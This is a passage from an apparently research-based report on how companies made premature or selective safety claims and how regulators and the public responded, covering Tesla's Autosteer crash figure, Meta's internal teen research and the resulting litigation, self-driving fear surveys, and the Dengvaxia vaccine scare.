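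Waymo has had its own failures. In 2025 it recalled its software twice, first because its cars had hit gates and chains, and then because they had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, who had minor injuries. Waymo said it had contacted NHTSA the same day. It also said that its car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. So a developer can promptly report bad news to a regulator while still making confident safety claims. However, the injury was much less severe than the one in San Francisco, and Waymo could give an account of the crash that favored its car.

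Cruise and Waymo differed in other ways too. Most of the unplanned stops that San Francisco complained about involved Cruise cars. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, told Michigan Public that people in the field had expected Cruise to have the worst accident because it "just kept charging ahead", although she said this after the accident. Luck also played a part, since the Nissan could have thrown the pedestrian in front of a Waymo car. Two companies are too few to separate these influences, but their similar claims cannot explain why only Cruise lost its permits.

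### Tesla's "almost 40 percent"

Tesla, unlike Cruise, could quote a regulator in support of its safety claims. Its Autopilot system steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay attentive. In May 2016 a Tesla with Autopilot on drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The next month Tesla called the data "unequivocal" and insisted that Autopilot with driver oversight produced a statistically significant improvement in safety over manual driving. NHTSA investigated and found no defect. In January 2017 it also announced that the crash rate of the Teslas it had studied fell by almost 40% after they received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers.

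NHTSA did not publish the crash counts or mileage behind this figure. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis company in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017 and sued in June. NHTSA refused the request in July, saying that releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The court ruled against NHTSA's position, and the agency released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

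Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs the calculation. NHTSA had counted 86 airbag-deployment crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards. The rate therefore fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles.

The problem was that NHTSA did not know the mileage at which Autosteer was installed in most of the cars. At best it had the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it, and for many cars one or both were missing.

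| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage known | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| No reading before | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

The remaining 135 cars hardly affect the result. For about 29,000 cars, NHTSA had counted 18 crashes before Autosteer but none of the miles the cars had driven by then, which made the earlier crash rate look higher than it was. Without those cars, the crash rate falls by about 11%, not 39%.

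Even the 11% is unreliable, because some cars had a gap between their two readings. They drove about 59 million miles in those gaps, which NHTSA counted as neither before nor after Autosteer. The data don't show how many of those miles the cars drove after getting Autosteer. These cars' crash rate fell by 77% if they drove all of them after, but rose by 61% if they drove all of them before.

A straightforward comparison is possible only for the 5,714 cars with an exact mileage, 13% of the total. Their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. But this figure is based on 96 crashes, so, allowing for chance, the true increase could have been from about 4% to 143%.

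Neither result shows whether Autosteer made driving safer or more dangerous. Both cover all driving after installation, including miles driven with Autosteer switched off. Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking and other safety features before Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles were driven without those features too. Cars wrecked before they could receive Autosteer never entered the data, which would make the earlier period look safer than it was. The 5,714 cars may also have differed from the rest. NHTSA could have compared them over the same months with Teslas of the same models that never had Autopilot, but it asked Tesla only for data on cars with Autopilot. Quality Control Systems Corp. did not claim that Autosteer caused crashes, and said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

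### How the figure entered Tesla's messaging

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the 40% figure on Twitter the day NHTSA published it. Claims Journal reports that Tesla cited it again in 2018, after a driver in California died when his car hit a highway barrier with Autopilot on. In May of that year, NHTSA described the comparison behind the figure as "cursory" and said it had not assessed how well Autosteer worked.

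NHTSA calculated the 40% figure from data Tesla had supplied, so Tesla could present a favourable reading of its own records as the finding of an independent regulator. The public could not check the figure for almost two years. When Quality Control Systems Corp. published its analysis, Tesla correctly objected that it covered only about 1% of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot, but the 40% figure came from the same data.

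Tesla had begun publishing its own crash figures. For the last quarter of 2018, it reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.6 million with it off. These figures don't establish whether Autopilot reduces crashes, because drivers used it mainly on major highways, where crashes are rarer. An insurance study cited by Quality Control Systems Corp. had found 13% fewer collision claims for cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant difference in injury claims.

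Publishing the 40% figure may have made NHTSA slower to act against Tesla. Quality Control Systems Corp. argued that by long resisting the release of the data, the agency had turned a weak safety claim into a policy of tolerating Autopilot crashes. Even so, NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers attentive. The agency might have taken just as long without the figure, because it usually waits for a pattern of crashes before it opens a defect investigation.

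### The dispute over names

Tesla also made claims through its product names. From May 2021 its website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make whole trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat. The cars could not drive themselves then and still could not in December 2025, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla may have expected its software to make such trips possible one day, but it had no evidence that the cars it was selling could already make them.

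The DMV brought its case in November 2023. Tesla later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Two years after the case began, a judge found both original names misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV accepted the findings in December 2025 but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and said it would suspend the sales licence only if Tesla failed to address its use of the word "Autopilot" within 60 days.

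Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing almost five years after the advertisements began, and avoided any suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Cruise lost its permits within about three weeks of its crash. The DMV can suspend a driverless permit immediately if it thinks the public is in danger, whereas the Tesla case required a hearing. A company considering a premature claim could reasonably conclude from Tesla's experience that it would have years to profit from the claim and could then escape punishment by withdrawing it.

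Buyers have also struggled to hold Tesla to its claims. Customers in California sued over its statement that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. They said the statement persuaded them to pay extra for software that did not work, which Tesla denies. In 2025 a federal judge let thousands of them sue together, because they had probably seen the statement on Tesla's website. An appeals court reversed this in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had read before paying. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case is still pending. Unless the customers find another way to sue as a group, each will have to prove separately that they saw the claim, and many would probably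 spend more on lawyers than they paid for the software.

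## Social media: public assurances and internal research

No regulator checked social media for safety before teenagers started using it, and social media companies, unlike carmakers, did not have to certify their products. The companies decided for themselves what to study and what to publish. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021, studied its young users in some detail but published little of what it learned. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and Congress, which allowed outsiders to compare the company's public statements with its research.

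### What Facebook told the public and what its researchers had found

In March 2021 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a House committee that, according to the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. In May the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' wellbeing was probably "quite small". In August two senators asked Facebook for its own research. The company replied that outside studies were inconclusive and did not send any of its own.

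The Journal published some of that research in September. Facebook's researchers had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Twelve days later, the company's head of research replied that the Journal had picked out the worst findings (Raychoudhury, 2021, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*). The slide's figure covered only girls who said they had body image problems. The survey asked about twelve problems, and for the other eleven, more girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

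| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

For the last two rows, the company published only the first two figures, and the third is the remainder.

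Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2021. Her written statement, *Testimony of Antigone Davis* (2021), gave the favourable result for eleven of twelve problems and quoted figures from the first four rows of the table. It did not say that the twelfth problem was body image. Facebook had released the slides the day before, so she could hardly have been hiding it, but she presented the facts selectively, as Milgrom's model predicts a seller will when free to choose which facts to present.

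Davis and Raychoudhury both stressed that the research had not measured cause and effect. Facebook went further in notes it added to the slides before releasing them, saying that the method could not even estimate the correlation between Instagram and mental health. The criticism was fair, because the researchers had asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them and had no comparison group. A girl might blame the app for unhappiness she would have felt anyway, or fail to notice that it was affecting her. The same limits apply to the favourable answers, so the survey can no more show that Instagram relieved sadness for 57% of these girls than that it made body image worse for a third of them.

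Part of the dispute was over which teenagers to count in the denominator. The Journal reported that 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Facebook answered that this was about 1% of everyone in the survey, which covered 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers. Both descriptions were accurate, and both rested on about 26 people. The finding that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression came from focus groups with only 40 participants, all of whom were already struggling with these problems.

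Business Insider reported that over 300 people signed an open letter to Zuckerberg saying that the methods they had seen fell short of the standards needed to study children's mental health, and asking the company to open its research to outside scientists. The company and its scientific critics agreed that the research was weak. Facebook treated this as a reason to doubt the bad findings, while the scientists took it as a sign that Facebook did not know how safe its product was, which is a bigger problem for a company that has been reassuring people.

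Facebook also had one study that could provide better evidence about causes. According to a filing by American school districts, unsealed in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a 2020 project reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The company cancelled further work, and one employee compared keeping quiet about the results to the conduct of tobacco companies. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, and that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them would naturally feel better after quitting. This is a weakness, since participants knew they had quit. Even so, the company had this result when Zuckerberg spoke to Congress about the benefits of social apps.

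Social apps can help some people, so his statement is better described as a half-truth than as a premature claim. Mosseri's description of Instagram's effect as "quite small" was closer to a premature claim. Some academics had reached the same conclusion, but they used data on social media in general, and Facebook's own surveys could not measure the size of Instagram's effect.

Meta's regular reports on harmful posts were another source of reassurance. The states that sued Meta in 2023 pointed out that the company had estimated bullying at 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. They contrasted this with an internal survey from that year, in which about 28% of users said they had seen bullying in the past week. Both figures can be correct. Someone who sees 100 posts a day sees 700 a week, and if 0.05% of them involve bullying, the chance of seeing at least one is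 1 − 0.9995^700, or about 30%. A parent who read only the first figure would probably have thought bullying was very rare.

### Did the company study less or record less?

*Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that in September 2021 Zuckerberg responded to the leak by asking his senior managers whether to stop studying harm to users' mental health. In one email, quoted by 9to5Mac, he wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". According to a news summary by Particle.news, managers discussed centralising the research, outsourcing it or disbanding some of the teams, and seem to have preferred centralising it.

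The emails show that a company may regret doing research after the public learns of it. Zuckerberg seems to have been annoyed that companies that studied harm got more criticism than companies that didn't. He could have felt the same if he had never said anything about teenagers' wellbeing, so the emails don't show that he was afraid of contradicting himself.

In 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" or "limit" parts of their work to reduce the company's liability (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*). Legal advice is normally confidential, but not if the client sought it to commit or conceal a fraud. Williams found probable cause to apply this exception, which is much less than a finding that Meta committed fraud. Meta called the discussions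 routine and said that no research findings "were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

In January 2026 a federal judge in California disagreed with Williams, holding that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). The District's appeal court let Williams's order stand in July, but only because the order was not clearly and indisputably wrong (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, had supported Meta in a brief that cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Lawyers evidently give this kind of advice to all sorts of companies, including ones that have made no bold claims.

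In September 2025 two former researchers on Meta's virtual-reality products, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn said a teenager in Germany had told researchers in an interview that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. He said Meta ordered the researchers to erase the evidence. He and other current and former employees also alleged that after Haugen's leak, lawyers began screening and sometimes vetoing research on young people's safety. Meta denied suppressing research. It said privacy law required it to delete data about children under 13 collected without parental consent, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 virtual-reality studies on social issues, including young people's safety.

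If the employees are right about the timing, the leak explains the change better than the earlier assurances do, since those had been in place for years. But the assurances made a leak riskier for the company, because states can sue under consumer-protection law when a company tells the public one thing while knowing another. A company that has promised safety therefore has another reason not to look for evidence of harm, since states could use its own research against it. Zuckerberg's remark about Apple makes sense given that risk, even if he wasn't thinking about the law.

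Meta's statements about children under 13 created a similar incentive. Davis told the Senate that they were not allowed on Instagram, that the company removed them "when we learn" of their accounts, and that it had removed over 600,000 accounts in three months. A company can keep this promise while removing fewer accounts if it learns of fewer. In the states' trial in August 2026, the former engineering director Arturo Béjar told jurors that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to these children (ABC7 San Francisco, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, 2026). He also testified that its culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). However, American law restricts the collection of data from children under 13 when a company actually knows their age,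 so Meta would have had a reason not to ask even if it had promised nothing.

Outside researchers have lost some access to Meta's data and gained some. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to track popular posts, and replaced it with a library that researchers must apply to use. Meta worked with outside academics on studies of the 2020 American election, and gave up any power to restrict their findings (Meta, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, 2023). Those studies were about politics, not teenagers' mental health. Meta now shares some teenagers' Instagram data with researchers through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, but only if their families consent. Families who agree may differ from those who don't, so studies of this data could miss some of the teenagers at greatest risk.

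### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

Nearly every state attorney general joined an investigation of social media that began in 2021, according to the Virginia Attorney General. Many of them sued Meta in 2023, and families and school districts brought thousands of other cases. By the end of 2026 the main results were these:

| Case | What it was about | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman in Los Angeles | Design that addicted her as a child | $6 million, from Meta and Google |
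| New Mexico, first case | Hiding harm to young people's mental health | $375 million, plus $567 million to address the harm |
| 47 states and four other jurisdictions | Addictive design, misleading statements and children's data | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years |
| New Mexico, second case | Misleading statements about privacy and harmful content | $25 billion |

The Los Angeles verdict depended mainly on how the companies had designed their products. The trial judge refused to overturn it (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube also appealed.

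The jury in New Mexico's first case addressed candour more directly, finding that Meta had hidden the full extent of the harm to mental health. A judge later added the $567 million for measures to protect young users (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). During the trial, jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Zuckerberg was asked about filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. He said he had not found the examples people gave him to be "clear evidence" of harm (Fortune, 2026). He was placing the burden of proof on critics, although Meta had not shown that the filters were safe.

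The states' federal trial started in Oakland on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement, so the jury never decided whether Meta had deceived anyone. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but must pay at least $12.1 billion, and another $5 billion if its main rivals accept similar obligations (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). The guaranteed amount is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Revenue was about $118 billion in 2021, the year of the leak, so even if the leak damaged people's trust in the company, it did not drive away many advertisers.

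Meta also agreed to limit how long and how late teenagers can use its apps unless a parent lifts the restriction, and to ban cosmetic surgery filters for them. The settlement forbids further misleading statements about Meta's safety features (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). An independent auditor will be able to see internal data and documents and report concerns to the states. But an expert quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents would still be unable to check Meta's claims themselves.

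The judge approved the deal on the day it was announced, though she was concerned about how Meta was handling legal privilege (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Texas settled separately, bringing the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026), and the family and school cases continue. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some critics said the restrictions would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. Meta has urged its rivals to adopt the same measures. If they do, demand for stricter laws may fall, as it did in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues when a whole industry joined a voluntary programme.

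New Mexico's second case against Meta, which did not concern teenagers' mental health, shows how expensive statements alone can be. It concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. In September the jury found that Meta had made 26 wilfully false statements about privacy, harmful content and Facebook's investigation of outside apps (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The jury counted some of them as 2.1 million violations each, roughly one for every resident of the state, for a total of almost 44 million. At up to $5,000 per violation, the penalty could have been $219 billion (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The judge reduced it to $25 billion, which grows by 15% a year until Meta pays.

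Meta argued that the jury had not found that a single New Mexican saw the statements or suffered from them, and had said after the verdict that it would appeal (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The award is over 4,000 times what the Los Angeles jury gave a woman it found the companies had harmed. Each buyer in the Tesla litigation may have to prove having seen the company's claim, but a state suing under consumer-protection law may not need to prove that anyone did. This kind of law has since been used against an AI developer too. If the award stands, companies will have a strong reason to avoid false assurances, but perhaps also to say less about safety.

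### Which laws followed, and why

At Davis's hearing, senators from both parties accused Facebook of misleading the public, and some compared it to the tobacco industry (Harty, 2021, *Facebook blasted by senators for following 'Big Tobacco's playbook'*). Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had asked Facebook for its research in August, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act the following February. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024. Instagram announced new restrictions on teenagers' accounts that September, the day before a House committee took up the bill. The House did not pass it before the session ended. The announcement may have been an attempt to pre-empt regulation, but many of the bill's opponents were worried about free speech, so Meta's promises were at most one reason it failed.

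Other governments acted sooner and relied less on what Facebook had concealed. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, nine months before the leak, and the EU adopted it in 2022. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must conduct yearly assessments of the risks they pose, including risks to children and mental wellbeing, and pay for independent audits. Approved researchers can demand unpublished data from these platforms. Haugen's testimony to the European Parliament in November 2021 probably strengthened support for these rules, but the Commission's proposal already included data access. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data.

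Britain's Online Safety Act also has older origins. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a great deal of material about suicide and self-harm online, took her own life in 2017. In 2019 the government proposed a new regulatory system, saying that voluntary measures had not gone far or fast enough. Its complaint about the companies' assurances was mainly that the companies had done too little, not that they had lied. Haugen gave evidence on the draft bill in October 2021. At Molly's inquest the following year, a Meta executive said much of what Molly had seen on Instagram was safe, and the coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Act in 2023, and platforms have had to comply with its main child-safety duties since July 2025.

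Australia took a simpler approach and banned under-16s from having accounts on major social media platforms. Parliament passed the ban in November 2024, and it took effect in December 2025. Companies that do not take reasonable steps to keep under-16s out face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The ban applies regardless of how well a platform manages the risk, so no safety claim can exempt a company from it. Davis had annoyed some members of an Australian parliamentary committee in June 2024 by telling them that she did not think social media had harmed children. But parents' campaigns, newspapers and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* probably did much more to bring about the ban.

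### Why no single event can settle the question

Depression is common among teenagers and has many causes, so a doctor who sees a depressed 15-year-old usually can't tell whether Instagram is responsible. By contrast, William McBride and Widukind Lenz could link thalidomide to birth defects because the defects were rare and distinctive, and Cruise's crash was on video.

Researchers still disagree about the overall effect. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that the harm is large enough to affect whole populations. The Shorenstein Center lists studies from Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere that found little evidence of a link, but notes that the public has seen only part of Meta's internal research. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* explains that Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that people often confuse, whether ordinary use is safe for a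 teenager and whether social media caused the rise in mental illness that began in the early 2010s. Ordinary use could be unsafe even if something else caused most of the rise.

Meta now points out that major depressive episodes among Americans aged 12 to 17 fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while their use of social media stayed the same or increased. This is fairly weak evidence about the second question, because many other things changed after the pandemic. It is also correlational, which was Meta's objection to the research Haugen leaked. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee published by openparliament.ca, a Meta representative more cautiously called the research "really mixed".

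Suppose social media makes one extra teenager in 100 depressed, raising the rate from 15% to 16%. Among a million teenagers, that would be 10,000 more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need a trial with about 20,500 teenagers in each group, and one group would have to stay off social media for months while most of their friends kept using it. A smaller study would probably find no significant effect, and a company could truthfully cite it as showing no clear evidence of harm.

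## Comparisons over time and across technologies

Experiments such as Batteux and colleagues' vaccine study measure trust within minutes of the bad news. Surveys that repeat the same question for several years can show whether real failures have a similar effect, how long it lasts, and whether trust was already falling beforehand.

### Fear of driverless cars before and after two crashes

AAA, an American motoring organisation, has asked drivers since 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The survey period includes two well-known crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

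| Survey | Drivers afraid to ride | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | – |
| April 2018, after the Uber crash | 73% | 1,014 |
| January 2019 | 71% | 1,008 |
| 2022, new method | 55% | – |
| January 2023, new method | 68% | 949 |
| January 2024, new method, after the Cruise crash | 66% | 1,010 |
| January 2025, new method | 61% | 888 |

AAA changed its method in between, so the first four figures can't be compared with the last four.

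Fear rose by 10 points around the time of the Uber crash. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans* gives a margin of error of 4 points for the April survey. If the December survey had a similar margin, a difference of more than about 6 points is unlikely to be chance, so the rise was probably real. But fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017, according to Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), so it was no higher after the crash than in early 2017. The crash may have reversed most of a real improvement, or the December figure may have been unusually low. AAA (2019) found that fear was still at about the April level the following January, so the effect lasted at least nine months.

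AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) found that fear of autonomous vehicles rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%. Their earlier trust did not protect the technology's reputation, although as the least fearful group they also had the most trust to lose.

The Cruise crash had no visible effect on the national figures. Carey reports in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* that 66% of drivers were afraid three months after the crash, compared with 68% a year earlier. Allowing for sampling error, the change could have been anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4. Fear had jumped from 55% to 68% more than eight months before the crash. Anyone who compared only 2022 with 2024 would see an 11-point rise and might well attribute it to the crash.

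AAA's director of automotive research, Greg Brannon, linked the earlier jump to crashes in which drivers had relied too much on driver-assistance systems. Puma's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* reports that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision. Misleading names may therefore have contributed to the crashes and, through them, to the fear. But AAA did not test this explanation, and Brannon said in 2019 that it was hard to explain why fear had barely changed over several years.

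The survey may also have missed damage from the Cruise crash. It asked about self-driving vehicles in general, so people could have stopped trusting Cruise without changing their answer. There was also little trust left to lose, since only 9% of drivers in the 2024 survey would have trusted a self-driving car and another 25% were unsure. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that the share who trusted the cars had risen to 13% a year later, and *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I and Showroom, 2025) puts the share who were afraid at 61%. The one-year fall in fear could be chance, but the 7-point fall since January 2023 is slightly more than chance would usually produce.

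A newer survey suggests that most Americans remain wary. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car. Discomfort includes milder feelings than fear, so the figure does not show that attitudes have worsened since 2025. Among people who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. The experience may have reassured them, but people who were already comfortable were also more likely to try it.

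Developers might reassure people more by showing them evidence. In AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020), 47% of drivers said they would feel safer knowing a self-driving car had passed rigorous testing and inspections. But 69% said they would feel safer with a human backup driver, which suggests many people would not rely on test results alone.

### Dengvaxia and vaccine confidence in the Philippines

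Confidence in vaccines fell much further in the Philippines after a safety scare over Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine made by the French company Sanofi Pasteur. Dengue is often more severe the second time a person catches it. Researchers suspect that the vaccine can act like a first infection, making people who have never had dengue more vulnerable to a severe case.

The Philippines licensed Dengvaxia in December 2015 and began vaccinating schoolchildren the following spring. In *Safe dengue vaccine*, a letter in the Inquirer, Sanofi's medical director in the country, Ruby Dizon, replied to criticism published in December 2016. Dizon assured the public that the vaccine was "safe and effective" and cited trials in which it had prevented 80% of dengue hospitalisations among people aged nine and over.

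The claim was premature as an assurance to every family. The trials were good evidence that the vaccine helped the average child of that age, but much weaker evidence for children who had never had dengue, because Sanofi had taken pre-vaccination blood samples from only a minority of participants and usually couldn't tell who had been infected. Results published in 2015 had also shown more hospitalisations among vaccinated children aged two to five, which is partly why Sanofi sold the vaccine only for older children. Some dengue researchers were already warning that the danger might depend on past infection rather than age.

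In November 2017 Sanofi announced that its own new analysis had confirmed that its dengue vaccine posed a risk to people who had never had dengue. Sridhar and colleagues published the details in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2018. Among participants aged 9 to 16 who had not had dengue before, 1.57% of those vaccinated and 1.09% of those unvaccinated were hospitalized with it over five years, a difference that could be due to chance in that age group. Among those who had already had dengue, the rates were 0.38% for the vaccinated and 1.88% for the unvaccinated.

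Over 830,000 Filipino children received at least one dose of the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia. According to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, probably 80% to 85% of the children in the programme had already had dengue. If the trial results applied to these children, fully vaccinating 1,000 of them would prevent about 12 hospitalisations and cause about one. The public and the media still blamed the vaccine for many of the dengue deaths among vaccinated children, although the vaccine was only partly effective and some of those vaccinated would have caught dengue anyway.

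*Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, compares national surveys from 2015 and 2018, the second of which included 1,500 people. The questions were about vaccines in general, not Dengvaxia.

| Statement | Strongly agreed in 2015 | Strongly agreed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are important | 93% | 32% |
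| Vaccines are safe | 82% | 21% |
| Vaccines are effective | 82% | 22% |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the loss, because a person who moved from "strongly agree" to milder agreement counts the same as one who came to think vaccines were dangerous. The two surveys were also more than two years apart, so they can't show whether confidence was already falling before Sanofi's announcement. It may have been, since the programme began shortly before a presidential election and politicians were arguing about it in 2016.

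Two years after the announcement, confidence had only partly recovered. de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* that the share of Filipinos strongly agreeing that vaccines were safe was 23 percentage points lower at the end of 2019 than in late 2015. This estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 40 points. The Philippines was among the ten most confident countries in 2015 but ranked no higher than 70th in 2019.

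It is harder to tell how many parents stopped vaccinating their children. *Mapping global trends* suggests the scare reduced routine vaccination, and *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* says vaccination rates plummeted, which helped measles and polio spread. *An Assessment of the Expanded Program on Immunization (EPI) in the Philippines* (Ulep and Uy, 2021) attributes most of the decline to supply problems. It notes that in 2014, before anyone used Dengvaxia and when public confidence was 95%, coverage had already fallen to almost 65% because clinics had run out of vaccines the previous year.

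Conclusions about coverage of BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, depend heavily on which figures are used. Official coverage fell from 70% in 2016 to 61% in 2018, but it had been falling since 2014 and rose to 75% in 2019. WHO and UNICEF (2026), which adjust the official data, estimate that coverage stayed at 89% or 90% throughout those years.

Valido, Laksanawati and Utarini (2018), in *Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities*, interviewed 12 people in Quezon City in November 2017 and held group discussions with 41 the following January. After the government suspended the dengue vaccination programme, parents regretted having taken part and trusted both the vaccine and public health institutions less. The study is too small to show how common these feelings were.

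Sanofi's safety claim alone cannot explain the crisis in the Philippines. The company also sold Dengvaxia as safe in other countries and made the same announcement about the vaccine's danger to all of them, but LSHTM reports that those countries only updated their guidelines and labels. The Philippines had vaccinated far more children than most of them, and its politicians were fighting over who was responsible. Critics also accused Sanofi of waiting too long to disclose the danger. But Sanofi did disclose it itself, and other companies may have concluded from the reaction that they would get little credit for doing the same.

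RotaShield, an American vaccine, provides a contrast. It protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In trials before its 1998 launch, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 given a placebo developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into itself. The difference could easily have been chance, but the label still listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and health officials watched for it. They suspended the vaccine in July 1999 after 15 reports of intussusception, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. The risk turned out to be roughly 1 in 10,000. Two later rotavirus vaccines went through trials with over 60,000 infants each, and American parents accepted them readily.

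RotaShield's maker was more cautious than Sanofi, and the authorities acted within a year. This fits the view that a modest claim makes a failure less damaging. But unlike Sanofi's vaccine, RotaShield was not given to 830,000 schoolchildren in a government campaign and did not become an issue in a national election. Nor did anyone measure American vaccine confidence before and after in the same way.

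### Blaming official communication

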